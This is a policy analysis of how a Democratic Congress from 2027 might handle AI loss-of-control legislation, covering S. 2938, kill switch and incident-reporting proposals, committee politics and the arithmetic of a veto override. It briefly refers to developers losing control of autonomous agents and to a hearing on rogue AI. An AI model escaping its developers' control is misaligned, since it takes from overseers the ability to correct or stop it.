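Democrats will set the agenda in both chambers from January 2027. Hawley will lose the subcommittee chairmanship that let him call the hearing on rogue AI. Blumenthal will be in the majority, which makes him the natural lead sponsor if the two senators reintroduce S. 2938. When Blackburn leaves, the bill will lose its only supporter on the Commerce Committee and her package will have no sponsor. The AI LEAD Act will need a new sponsor because Durbin is retiring.

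Cantwell is likely to be the next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. She wants developers to report when they lose control of autonomous agents, so she may be more receptive to such a provision than Cruz was. But she has her own framework, and S. 2938 ran into trouble partly because the chair had his own plan. In the House, Lieu has become chair of the Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. He told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could still pass his kill switch bill before the session ends.

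Some Democrats would rather move AI out of the existing committees. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee and asked for a "day one plan for responsible regulation", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cruz said that moving the issue out of his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the Senate leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

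The president's veto remains the largest obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators and 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives,

assuming that no Democrat defects. The vote to advance the energy bill suggests that such majorities are possible on some subjects. Nobody has yet assembled one for a frontier bill.

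Democrats may also find it harder to trade preemption for Republican votes. Trahan and Lieu both want federal rules that states can exceed, which is what the safety coalition asked for. But what companies and many Republicans most want from a federal law is a uniform national standard. Democrats who refuse to offer one will have a bill that advocates like better, but they will have fewer ways to win the Republican votes they need.

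Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Doing so would make a presidential signature more likely, but it would favour the provisions on minors and content that were already ahead.

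The polls cited here do not show which kind of provision voters would prefer. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, and many of these people may have been thinking of their electricity bills. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

Loss-of-control provisions have little chance of advancing even in the last weeks of the old Congress. The AI provision most likely to be added to the annual defence bill restricts chip sales to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding it. For 2027, AP lists mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation and a kill switch among the leading Democratic proposals. S. 2938 would have the government evaluate advanced models independently of their developers, but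 it requires neither incident reports nor a kill switch. If a loss-of-control provision advances in the next Congress, its text may come more from Trahan, Lieu or Cantwell than from Hawley.
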